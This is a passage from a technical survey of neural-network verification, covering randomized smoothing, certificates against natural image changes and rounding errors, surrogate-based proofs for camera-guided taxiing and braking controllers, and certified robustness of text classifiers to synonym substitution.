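Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior altogether. It turns a classifier into a new one by majority vote: add random noise to the image many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, the vote cannot change within this radius:

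R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the votes is safe within a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% is safe within 1.16.

The proof bounds how much any classifier could react to a shift in the image. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the winning label from the others and the image moves straight towards it. The winning probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals R. The proof holds for networks of any size or design, including models far too large for branch and bound.

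The vote only estimates p, so the guarantee is statistical. With 100,000 noisy copies and an accepted error rate of 0.1% per image, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. Certifying each image also requires running the classifier 100,000 times.

The radius R measures distance differently from ε. It is an ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while ε limits the largest single change (the ℓ∞ distance). If every one of d colour values changes by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate with radius R therefore covers a simultaneous change to every value of only

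ε = R / √d

With R = 1, this is 4.6/255 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.7/255 for the 150,528 values of a typical photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Stored images change in whole steps of 1/255, so the ImageNet certificate covers one-step changes to about 65,000 of the values but not to all of them.

A different kind of noise would not solve this problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) proves that for a broad class of noise distributions, the certifiable ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

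The best-known improvement in accuracy came from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) did this by putting an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Simultaneous change to every value |
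|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 65.5% | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 35.5% | 4.6/255 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 71.1% | 0.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 54.3% | 0.7/255 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing's 65.5% is about as good as the best certified accuracy in the 2026 table for 2/255, although the newer networks have proofs rather than statistical guarantees. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies a majority of photographs, which is impressive for 1,000 classes, but the certificates cover only very small changes. The certified change shrinks with the square root of d, so systems that use more detailed images get weaker guarantees.

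### Rotation, lighting and camera motion

Even a perfect certificate for a pixel box would not cover most of the changes in a real camera's images. A passing cloud can darken every pixel by far more than 8/255, and turning the camera by one degree moves sharp edges across many pixels. Both produce images far outside the box, though a person would see the same scene. The box also contains many finely tuned noise patterns that no lens would produce. In terms of the four assumptions, local robustness provides a property that people can write down, but its domain is a poor match for the images a real camera produces.

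Researchers have responded by certifying natural changes directly. These changes affect thousands of pixels but often depend on only one or two numbers, which restores a factored input space around each image. Suppose the same amount b, between −0.1 and 0.1, is added to every colour value. A single pixel box containing all these images needs a radius of 25.5/255, far more than current networks can withstand. But the images form a line, so a verifier can cut the range of b into 100 pieces. Each piece fits into a pixel box with a radius of about 0.26/255, which is small enough to verify easily, and the 100 proofs together cover the full range of brightness.

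Rotation is harder because each pixel's value depends on the angle in a complicated way. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) bound each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle. They find these functions by sampling, then correct them so that the bounds hold for every angle in the range. A verifier can then treat the angle as the input. The same approach works for scaling, shearing and combinations of these transformations.

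When no formula describes how an image changes, a generative model can produce the changed images instead. One VNN-COMP benchmark feeds the output of a network that draws slanted versions of a handwritten digit into a digit classifier. The set X is a small ball in the drawing network's input variables. In 2026, six tools settled all 72 properties, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. The proofs cover only the images that the drawing network produces, which may not include every slanted digit a person would write.

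The MetaRoom benchmark tests image classifiers under camera motion, using detailed three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes from which a program can calculate what a camera would see from any position. The networks recognise 20 kinds of object in images with 5,376 colour values. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026 solved 99 of the 100 properties, 93 of them with proofs. But the camera moves at most about 0.00001 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns at most about 0.00025 degrees. At that rate, covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 proofs, and one degree of rotation would take 2,000.

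The benchmark also turns each movement into a pixel box, which records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. The box contains many combinations of pixel values that the camera would never produce, so some of the six counterexamples could be false alarms. A method that kept the camera's position as a variable would avoid this problem and might handle larger movements.

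Certifying a network against changes in brightness, angle and position only partly answers the objection. Each of these changes can be described by a single number, and the certificates cover situations that occur. But combining the changes multiplies the work, since dividing each of the three ranges into 100 pieces gives a million boxes to check, and every certificate still starts from one labelled image. Nobody has a comparable number for snow on a road sign or a pedestrian in an unusual costume. A failure under small pixel changes still matters because it shows a fault that an attacker could use, but success is much weaker evidence that the network will work on the road.

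### Rounding errors between proof and program

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the program that runs in a car or a phone rounds after every operation, so it may compute something slightly different from the function in the proof. The verifier may also round its own bounds in the wrong direction, as with Reluplex.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Adding a second 1 also leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. Graphics processors and mathematical libraries add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same network can produce different scores on two machines.

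Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a simple function that some networks use in place of a ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

With exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for 15.000003, so a proof that assumes the function never decreases does not hold for the program. The difference is tiny, but a network combines thousands of such operations. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding differences were large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce. An attacker who knows how the hardware rounds can search near a decision boundary for inputs where the program's output differs from what was proved.

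At VNN-COMP in 2025, some counterexamples changed the network's answer on one machine but not on another. Since 2026, the organisers have rerun every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output in the rerun misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still receives its points, but the counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring reproducible but does not settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

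Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors. PyRAT, for example, rounds its bounds outwards when it runs on a CPU, so that they still contain every real-valued result. An engineer could also account for rounding in the deployed program by requiring the correct label's score to exceed every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error. That requires a reliable limit on the error for the particular chip and library, and the standard file format for networks doesn't contain enough detail to derive one.

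The more direct solution is to verify the program's code. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The right answer for each piece was known in advance. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases, a wrong answer in 3%, and no answer in the rest. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code for mathematical functions they lacked made little difference.

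The largest network in that test is about 1/800 the size of VGG-16. For image classifiers of practical size, engineers can currently choose between a proof about an idealised network and tests of the real program.

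## Camera-guided taxiing and braking

Certificates for pixel boxes, brightness or camera angle all start from one labelled image. For a vehicle that steers by camera, verification can start from the vehicle's position instead, because its safety depends on where it is. For example, an aircraft taxiing down a runway is safe while it stays within 10 metres of the centre line. Its state consists of its distance from the centre line and its heading error (the angle between its nose and the runway). The safety property is easy to express with these two numbers, but the controller receives a picture instead, and no known formula gives the picture a camera will take from a given position.

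*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a taxiing controller by searching for sequences of pixel noise that would steer it off the runway. Failing to find such a sequence does not prove that none exists, and pixel noise does not resemble the changes that occur in real runway images, such as skid marks and different lighting.

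### Replacing the camera with a generative model

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified the same controller by replacing its camera with a perception surrogate, a generative model that draws a picture for any given state. (This is Sydney Katz. The Katz of Reluplex is Guy Katz.) The aircraft is a Cessna in the flight simulator X-Plane, taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Once per second, the control network estimates the two state variables from the picture, and a fixed formula sets the steering angle:

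steering angle = −0.74 × distance from the centre line − 0.44 × heading error

An aircraft that is 5 metres off to one side and parallel to the runway steers back by 3.7 degrees.

The method works as follows:

1. Shrink the pictures. The original has 200 × 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 values. Cropping it, removing the colour and reducing the resolution leaves 8 × 16 grey pixels, or 128 values, which is all the controller reads.
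2. Collect 10,000 such pictures from random positions up to 11 metres from the centre line, with heading errors of up to 30 degrees.
3. Train a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, draws pictures, while a second tries to tell them from real ones. The generator receives the state and two additional numbers, called latents, which account for what the state leaves out, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
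4. Train a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator, because verifiers can handle it more easily.
5. Feed the small generator's output into the controller. The combined network takes four numbers, the state and the two latents.
6. Divide the possible states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, use bound propagation to find the lowest and highest steering angle that any state in the cell can produce with any allowed latents.
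7. Use these limits and the equations of motion to list every cell the aircraft could be in one step later.

The surrogate's four inputs are few enough to cover with cells, unlike the 128 pixel values. The last step produces a table of 16,384 cells and their possible successors, which a computer can search the same way as the traffic-light table.

This search covers the closed loop, unlike the proofs for ACAS Xu, which did not rule out the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position there if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards, and the aircraft probably does leave the runway from many of them. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centre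 within 16 seconds and stays there.

The guarantee covers only latents between −0.8 and 0.8. The generator was trained with latents between −1 and 1, but Katz and colleagues found that values near the limits often produced pictures with artefacts, so they left those values out of the proof.

### Errors that build up over many steps

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives two reasons why this method overestimates where a vehicle can go. The first arises within a single step, because the method calculates the range of steering angles for a whole cell without keeping track of which state each angle belongs to. If the heading error in a cell lies between 0 and 2 degrees and the controller always corrects half of it, the new error lies between 0 and 1 degree. But a verifier that uses only the range of corrections, 0 to 1 degree,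 has to allow for any new error from −1 to 2 degrees.

The second error comes from rounding the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues show its effect on an emergency braking system, which has to stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the car's distance to the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. A grid of 100 × 100 cells covers these states, so each cell is 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A car almost 60 metres away that moves at 0.3 metres per second or less would stop within three centimetres. But one control step of 0.05 seconds can take it just into the next cell, and the method then has to allow for the car being anywhere in that cell, again at 0.3 metres per second. After 99 such steps, the method can no longer exclude a crash.

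Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by composition, which adds the equations of motion to the combined network so the verifier tracks how each action depends on the state. They reduce the second by unrolling, which chains the surrogate, the controller and the equations of motion together for two or three steps and rounds to whole cells only at the end. The region where the taxiing aircraft finally settles shrinks from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with composition alone and 240 with two unrolled steps.

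For the braking system, which reads images of 32 × 32 pixels, one-step analysis cannot prove any cells safe. Two-step analysis proves 384 cells safe, and three-step analysis proves 2,669. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 cells, which leaves 3,868, or 38.7%, undecided. Analyzing more than three steps took too much computation.

A slower controller was easier to verify but braked slightly worse. Updating the brakes 10 times per second instead of 20 reduced the undecided share to 7.4%, because the verifier rounded less often, but it also raised the number of cells with crashes by 1.7%.

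### A latent variable for the height of the sun

The latents of a GAN have no physical meaning, so it is hard to say which conditions a proof covers. The braking generator has four latents, drawn from a standard normal distribution during training, but Cai and colleagues allow only values between −0.01 and 0.01 in the proof. A random draw from the training distribution would fall within all four ranges about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers roughly one typical picture for each distance, with hardly any variation.

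*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a surrogate called a world model, a network that learns to generate what a system would observe in its environment. For the colour version of the braking system, its only latent is a physical quantity, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The distance and speed determine the layout of the picture, and the latent then rescales and shifts the brightness of whole layers. The model has only 28,591 parameters and learned from 240 drives in the driving simulator CARLA. The proof lets the sun take a new height at every step, which is more variation than any real drive contains. This makes the proof harder, but it also covers drives in which the sun stays still.

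Their procedure sends each cell through a series of analyses, starting with the cheapest:

- Falsification simulates 5,000 random starting states and latents from the cell. A single confirmed crash marks the whole cell as unsafe, even if other states in it are safe.
- Forward analysis calculates limits on distance and speed after each step. It proves the cell safe if the car must have stopped before the lower limit on its distance reaches zero. If the limits are too loose, the procedure tightens them or splits the cell into smaller parts, up to 36 for almost all cells and 144 for three cells of the grey benchmark.
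- Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps and bounds them together, as Cai and colleagues do.
- Backward analysis starts from the crashes and works out which earlier states could lead to one. If none of these states lies within the forward limits at some intermediate step, the cell is safe.

Backward analysis helps because the forward limits get looser with every step. For example, the model's car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second even without braking, so it rolls to a stop from 5 metres per second within about 5 metres. Once the forward limits show that the car is at least 6 metres away and moving at no more than 5 metres per second, it cannot crash, and the forward analysis can stop.

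| System | Analysis by | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey images, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour images, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Akinwande and colleagues call a cell resolved if they have proved it safe or found a crash in it. They resolved every cell in the grey benchmark and found crashes in more than a third of them. On the colour benchmark, they resolved 82% of the cells and proved 47% safe. When they published, they had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Backward analysis provided most of the proofs, 3,774 for grey images and 4,216 for colour, while symbolic analysis provided only three in total. Akinwande and colleagues do not know why symbolic analysis provided so few.

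Many cells are safe or unsafe whatever the camera shows. At full braking, the model's car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, which is not enough to avoid a crash from about 32% of the possible states. From about 38% of the states, the car would stop in time even if the controller never braked. The controller's vision therefore matters in only about 30% of the state space. Few of the crashes were avoidable, so they count less against the controller. The proofs also show less about the vision system than their number suggests, because up to 3,850 of the 4,677 cells proved safe for colour images would be safe without a working camera. The remaining 800 or more do provide evidence about the vision system.

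The colour result also applies to a modified controller. The original benchmark estimates distance with a network that contains attention layers, which are hard to bound, so Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network instead. In a 10-hour test on a graphics processor, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

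### Measuring how faithful the surrogate is

All these theorems cover the images a surrogate can generate. They hold for the real camera only to the extent that the surrogate is faithful to it, and researchers have measured its faithfulness in several ways.

Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each of their 10,000 pictures to the nearest picture the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. This tests directly whether the set X contains the pictures that occur, but the generator was trained on the same 10,000 pictures, so the results don't show how closely it can match new ones.

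Akinwande and colleagues therefore compared surrogates on pictures they had not used to train their world models. Pixel error is the root mean square difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity is 1 for identical pictures.

| Task | Surrogate | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN used in the proof | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | largest world model | 0.032 | 0.904 |
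| Braking, grey | GAN used in the proof | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | world model | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model used in the proof | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models do better than the GANs on every task. The braking comparison may favour them, because they were tested on drives from the same collection they were trained on, while the GANs' training images are unpublished. The grey benchmark is the only one that is completely resolved, and its proof uses the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity in the table.

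Even the colour world model's error of 0.118, or about 30/255, is large compared with the radii in the previous section. An attacker can often change an ordinary classifier's answer with a change of 2/255. The real pictures therefore mostly lie outside the set that the theorem covers, though they may differ only in details that don't affect the controller. An accidental difference is far less harmful than one chosen by an attacker, but we can't tell from the pixel error alone whether it is harmless.

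The controller's reaction to the pictures is a more relevant measure. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the actions a controller takes on real and generated pictures, and the resulting paths. In one task, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. A surrogate trained mainly to match the pictures had less than a twentieth of the GAN's squared pixel error, but the car's path still deviated by 3.05% of the range of possible states, nearly as much as the GAN's 3.52%. Training the surrogate to also make the controller act as it would on real pictures reduced the deviation to 0.07%, although the pictures became slightly less accurate. However, such a surrogate is fitted to one controller, so engineers have to check it again if they retrain the controller.

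Geng and colleagues also disagree with Akinwande and colleagues about latents. Geng's surrogate has none, so it generates exactly one image for each state. With the same verifier, this made the bounds on how safely the system behaves between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model has no environmental variation to verify. Latents do widen the bounds, but a proof for one image per state doesn't cover a low sun or a wet road. For a vehicle that drives outdoors, a few physical latents seem the better choice, even though they leave more cells undecided.

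None of these comparisons can turn the theorem into a proof about the real camera, because they average over a finite sample and a proof has to hold for the worst case. Even if a surrogate matched all 1,002 held-out taxiing pictures well enough for the controller to act correctly, the true rate of bad matches could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At one picture per second, that would be one bad match every five or six minutes. This estimate also assumes that future pictures come from the same conditions as the sample.

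### Shadows, early light and a crossing runway

That assumption can fail badly. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing system. It performs the same task as the controller Katz and colleagues verified, but uses a different network. Fremont and colleagues varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position in X-Plane. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there until the end of a 30-second run. It succeeded in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

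Fremont and colleagues traced the failures to specific conditions. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image and caused errors, which disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft veered off completely about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. When the researchers gave the steering controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, it succeeded in all the runs that had failed, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

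Katz and colleagues took all their pictures from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, starting about 300 metres from the runway's beginning. Nothing in these pictures would teach a surrogate to draw a crossing runway, and testing it on held-out pictures from the same stretch would not reveal the omission. Their theorem is about a different network from TaxiNet, so TaxiNet's failures do not contradict it, but it could not have been used to predict such failures either. The theorem again depends on the matching-domain assumption. Physical latents make such omissions easier to notice, because a reader can see that the list includes the height of the sun but not rain.

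Retraining on pictures from more varied conditions raised TaxiNet's success rate to 82%, and a version trained on more evenly spread conditions left the runway in 0.6% of runs. Neither the simulator nor the search rules out other failures. But the search found conditions that nobody had thought to put into a surrogate, so it makes sense to run a search before deciding which latents a proof should cover.

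### Statistical links to the real system

A surrogate can also be built from the geometry of a scene. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a three-dimensional scene that software reconstructs from photographs, using many small, blurred spots of colour. It calculates limits on the value of every pixel across a range of camera positions. This avoids a GAN's meaningless latents, but the proof still depends on how well the reconstruction matches the real place.

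Other researchers accept that the link to the real system will be statistical and try to state its strength exactly. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) verifies small controllers that read the state directly and are trained to imitate the image controller, so the proof needs no generated pictures. It then runs both types of controller from the same random starting points and records the largest gap between their paths in each run. With 99 runs and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the method would widen the verified region by the 95th smallest gap. The image controller's path from a new random start would then stay within the widened region with a probability of at least 95%. The method makes no assumption about how the gaps are distributed, but it requires that the new start and the new pictures come from the same source as the sample.

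Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the case where the surroundings change. They measure how often a vision system makes errors of different sizes in each region of the state space, and allow a range around each frequency. A model checker then calculates the lowest probability of safe behaviour across all frequencies within those ranges. When the system moves to a new environment, they collect new data and estimate how likely the error frequencies there are to fall within the same ranges. The guarantee combines this estimate with the safety probability, for example 90% confidence that the system is safe with a probability of at least 95%.

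The overall confidence depends on how the regions' confidences are combined. Peper and colleagues' theorem applies to their most conservative method, which takes the lowest confidence of any region, but a region with little new data can reduce this figure to almost zero. In practice they prefer the median, which distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar environments well. But up to half of the regions can have a lower confidence than the median, and a vehicle may be in one of them when the danger is greatest.

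## Text classifiers under word substitution

A vehicle's position and the height of the sun determine much of the picture its camera takes, but no similar list of variables determines how a person will phrase a sentence. Text also has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The number of changed letters doesn't reliably measure how much the meaning has changed, because changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

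Someone therefore has to list the changes that should not matter. The usual list consists of synonyms, and the property has this form:

If x is formed by replacing any number of words in x₀ with their listed synonyms, then x gets the same label as x₀.

A sentence of ten words with five synonyms each has six choices in every place, which makes 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 variants. A computer could still run a small classifier on all of them, but longer texts are out of reach. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the variants of film reviews from the website IMDB and found a median of 10³¹ per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. (This is Robin Jia, not the Jia who rounded the inputs of ACAS Xu.)

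### Sixty million sentences in one box

A text classifier first turns each word into an embedding. For every number in the embedding, Jia and colleagues take the lowest and highest value among the word and its synonyms. With 300 numbers per word, the ten-word sentence becomes a box with 3,000 dimensions, and finding it takes only 60 embeddings. Interval arithmetic then bounds the network's outputs over the box, as it does for images. If the right label scores highest everywhere in the box, it scores highest for all 60 million variants.

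The box also contains many points that are not on the list. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with "fine" at (1, 4) and "nice" at (4, 1). The smallest box around both runs from 1 to 4 in each direction, so it includes the point (4, 4), which belongs to neither word. If "awful" is there, a good classifier will give that point the opposite label, and the proof will fail even though no listed variant causes an error. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training an extra layer that moves the embeddings so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. Without that layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development reviews.

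They also considered giving all synonyms the same embedding, which would guarantee the property. But synonyms form chains, and each link shifts the meaning a little. Merging every chain would put 19,122 of the vocabulary's 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit how many words or letters may change. With at most three changes, the ten-word sentence has 16,176 variants, but a box around them still includes sentences in which all ten words have changed. Huang and colleagues therefore use a different shape. Let a and b be the changes to the embeddings from two single substitutions. The sentence with both substitutions is then halfway between two points:

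x₀ + a + b = ½(x₀ + 2a) + ½(x₀ + 2b)

A shape with corners at x₀ and at every sentence one substitution away, scaled up from x₀ by a factor of 2, therefore contains all sentences with up to two substitutions. For three substitutions, the factor is 3. The ten-word sentence has 50 single substitutions, so the shape has only 51 corners. The verifier passes each corner through the first layer and uses intervals from there on. This shape is also too large, because a corner such as x₀ + 3a moves one word three times as far as its synonym, usually to a point that matches no word.

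### Certified results since 2019

Both teams used certified training, as researchers do for images. Jia and colleagues' results for a convolutional network on IMDB show how much this training matters. The attack searches for variants that change the label, so it gives an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under substitution, while the certified accuracy is a lower bound.

| Training | Correct after the attack | Certified |
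|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, with random variants added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds in the objective | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the last network, the true figure must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. As with images, the guarantee reduces accuracy, which fell from 89% to 81% on unaltered reviews. Jia and colleagues certified 72.7% of examples in a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Huang and colleagues report that their training hardly reduced ordinary accuracy, but they used shallow networks and allowed at most three changes during training.

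*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) raises certified accuracy to 76.45% on IMDB and reaches 90.58% on Yelp reviews. The small gain on IMDB may partly reflect different synonym lists. The increase in network size is more important. The method works with BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, for which interval bounds are too loose to use. The method uses a form of randomized smoothing, so its guarantee is statistical.

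Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, survey the field and find the same division between methods that give actual proofs, which handle networks of up to about a million parameters, and smoothing, which has reached about a billion. Nearly all the methods allow only changes to single words or letters, or small shifts of the embeddings, which don't cover a completely reworded question.

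### Regions with hardly any sentences in them

Casadio and colleagues tried to cover rewordings of whole sentences. One of their classifiers recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question that some laws require it to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a small network with 30 inputs classifies the result.

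A verifier works on regions of this 30-dimensional space, in which every sentence is represented by a point. Most points don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can list the sentences in a given region. A proof can therefore cover infinitely many points but almost no text, a problem that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap.

To measure this, they generated variants of the sentences by introducing typos, deleting or reordering words and, for medical questions, having a language model rewrite them. They counted how many variants fell inside different kinds of region. A geometric region is a cube of fixed size around each known sentence. A semantic region is the smallest box around a sentence and several automatic rewordings of it, rotated to fit them more tightly. The table gives results for networks trained in the ordinary way and verified with ERAN, which uses abstract interpretation.

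| Regions | Chatbot questions: regions proved | Chatbot questions: variants inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, 0.05 in each direction | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

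The proofs succeed for a high share of the small cubes. But for medical questions, these cubes contain just 10 of 11,209 new variants, so the proofs cover little more than the sentences the researchers already had. Cubes ten times wider have 10³⁰ times the volume and contain many more variants, but most of the proofs then fail.

Semantic regions are a better compromise. For chatbot questions, they have about the same volume as the large cubes, yet they contain more variants and ERAN can prove more of the regions, so shape matters as well as size. Better verifiers and training also help. Marabou, a complete verifier developed from Reluplex, proved 11.69% of the semantic regions for chatbot questions and 61.57% for medical ones. After Casadio and colleagues trained the medical classifier to resist attacks within its regions, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of them.

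The percentages of variants in the table count every region, whether or not a verifier proved it. Casadio and colleagues also counted variants in proved regions alone, using a wider range of rewordings. For the best networks, these regions contain 21.65% of the variants of chatbot questions and 70.6% of the variants of medical ones. But the researchers appear to have built the regions from the same variants they counted, so the figures are weak evidence about phrasings that nobody generated. For example, "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" call for the same answer, but a proof for the region around one may not cover the other.

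### Proved regions with the wrong sentences in them

A region can also include sentences that do not belong there. In one example, a user expressed a wish to chat to a human and then asked "are you one?" The language model Vicuna reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If such a sentence helps to define a region, the verifier can produce a valid proof that the classifier labels it as an identity question, but the label will still be wrong because the specification wrongly includes the sentence.

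Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. Of the chatbot questions that Vicuna had reworded, one person judged that the label no longer fit 20% and the other 24%. They often disagreed about which ones, so the correct label is uncertain for some of these questions.

The researchers also looked for sentences of the opposite class inside proved regions. They found some in at most 3 of the 3,400 regions for chatbot questions and in none of the 989 for medical ones. This is reassuring, but they searched only sentences that their programs had generated.

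Kaulen and colleagues describe safeNLP, a VNN-COMP benchmark that came from this work. It has 1,080 properties, each with a 20-second time limit. Its two networks each take 30 inputs and have about 4,000 parameters, less than a third as many as an ACAS Xu network. The tools verify only these networks, not the language model that produces the embeddings. The smallest such model in Casadio and colleagues' study has 22 million parameters, so a proof about the classifier would cover about 0.02% of the complete system's parameters.

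### Why attention is hard to bound

Verifying the language model as well would mean bounding its attention layers, in which each word's weight depends on the scores of all the words. If the score of word j lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, Jia and colleagues use this upper limit for the weight of word c:

exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum of exp(lⱼ) over all other words)

In a ten-word sentence where every score lies between −1 and 1, the upper limit on each word's weight is 0.45. The real weights add to 1, but the ten upper limits add to 4.5, because the intervals do not include the constraint that one weight can rise only if others fall.

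The layer then multiplies each weight by a value that also varies. If all the values lie between −1 and 1, their weighted average must too, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −4.5 to 4.5. If each of twelve layers made the ranges 4.5 times too wide, the final bounds would be about 70 million times too wide. Jia and colleagues still certified 72.4% of examples for a shallow attention network. More precise methods limit how much the bounds widen, but deep transformers remain difficult to verify. The developers of the vision transformers in VNN-COMP reduced them to two or three layers with three attention heads and replaced the usual type of normalisation.

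Another approach is to limit, during training, how much the output can change when the embeddings change. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that this conflicts with what makes transformers useful. Attention often has to focus sharply on one word, and a model that barely reacts to small changes may be unable to distinguish "with nuts" from "without nuts". They add that the bounds on the output's change get looser with every layer, so the resulting certificates are too weak to justify the loss in ability.

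### Black-box checks and decidability

A verifier could use only a model's answers, not its internals. Agarwal and colleagues state that a sound verifier of this kind must, in the worst case, query essentially every text up to the maximum length. They give no proof, but a short argument supports the claim. Suppose a verifier declares a property proved after trying all texts except one. Another model could give the same answers to all those texts and an unacceptable answer to the remaining one. The verifier cannot tell the two models apart, so it would wrongly declare the property proved for the second model too.

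Trying every text of up to four tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary would already take nearly 200,000 years at a million queries per second. The argument does not apply to a verifier that reads the weights, such as the program that proved the accuracy of the four-number transformer from a small set of pure sequences. It also does not rule out statistical guarantees from random samples, or proofs for a short list of texts.

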